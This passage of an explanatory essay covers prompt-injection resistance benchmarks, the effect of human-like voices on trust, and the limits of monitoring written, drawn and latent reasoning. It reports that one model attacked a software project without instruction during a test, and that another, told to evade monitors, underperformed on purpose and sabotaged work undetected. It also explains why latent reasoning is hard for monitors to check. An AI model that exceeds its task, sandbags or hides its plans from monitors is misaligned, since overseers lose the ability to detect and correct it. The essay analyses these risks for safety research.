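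Resistance to these attacks is improving quickly. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 percent for Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. If each attack were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 98 percent against Sol and 19 percent against Astra. An agent that browses the web all day for millions of users will meet far more than 100 attacks. The published rates also combine instructions in text with those in images, so they don't show whether models are more vulnerable to instructions in images.

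Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, including in computer and browser use. Mythos 5 had the best result on a Gray Swan benchmark when Anthropic released it. But Mythos 5 also attacked a software project during the British test without anyone telling it to, so a model can be very good at ignoring strangers' instructions and still exceed the limits of its own task.

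### How a human voice affects trust

People respond to voices as signs of a mind. In a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, 100 people used a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, a gender and a human voice trusted it more than those whose car drove identically but had none of these. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from the voice rather than the name, and the car only played recorded lines. Today's voice models pause, laugh and answer interruptions, which may well make the effect stronger.

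More trust would be harmless if people gave it only to more accurate answers. When a person hesitates, listeners reasonably take it as a sign of doubt. But a voice model learns to hesitate from how people sound, and its hesitations may have little to do with how likely the answer is to be wrong. When a badly calibrated model answers in writing, the reader at least has time to go back and check.

The best evidence about reliance on chatbots comes from a 2025 trial by Cathy Mengying Fang, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. At first, people who used a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. This advantage shrank with heavier use, particularly for the neutral voice. In every group, people who chose to spend more time with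 the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent, although loneliness may also have led them to use it more.

So a human-sounding voice doesn't simply make people dependent, and how much they use it may matter more than how it sounds. The trial used an older voice model and measured feelings and habits, not whether people believed wrong answers. OpenAI's score for emotional reliance doesn't measure this either, since it is based on the model's replies rather than on the people who hear them. A direct test would give listeners and readers the same set of answers, half of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones each group accepted.

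### Checking reasoning that isn't in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to search this text for signs of trouble. This monitoring has limits even when the reasoning is in words. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model may also sincerely write a bad justification that a monitor then accepts.

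Reasoning in pictures is easier to check in some ways. When BAGEL draws a half-unfolded sheet of paper, anyone can see at a glance whether the holes are in the right places, which is much harder with a grid of symbols. But a picture shows a state without the reason for it. A drawing of a cup on someone else's desk may be a prediction, a goal or something to avoid. A picture can also look more definite than the model's reasoning, because an image generator fills in plausible detail. And a correct drawing doesn't prove that the model used it, since a probe could read maze positions from BAGEL's representations even when its written reasoning left them out.

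Latent reasoning, in which a model reasons with internal lists of numbers without writing anything down, is harder still. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to feed its last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The model could then keep several possible next steps open at once, which helped with some logic problems. A JEPA that plans by predicting representations reasons in a similar way.

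By a rough calculation, such a state can hold nearly 4,000 times as much information as a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. An Emu3 picture can hold about as much as the list. Models use only part of this capacity, but anyone monitoring them doesn't know in advance which part.

Probes can recover facts that researchers think to look for, such as where a robot's arm is. They are much less useful for finding a plan nobody anticipated, which a person can notice when reading a model's reasoning as text. Researchers could measure the difference by training versions of one model to solve the same tasks with written, drawn or latent steps, planting a few cases of sabotage, and comparing how many reviewers catch. If latent reasoning proved only slightly more capable but much harder to review,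 developers would have a good reason to keep their models reasoning in words.
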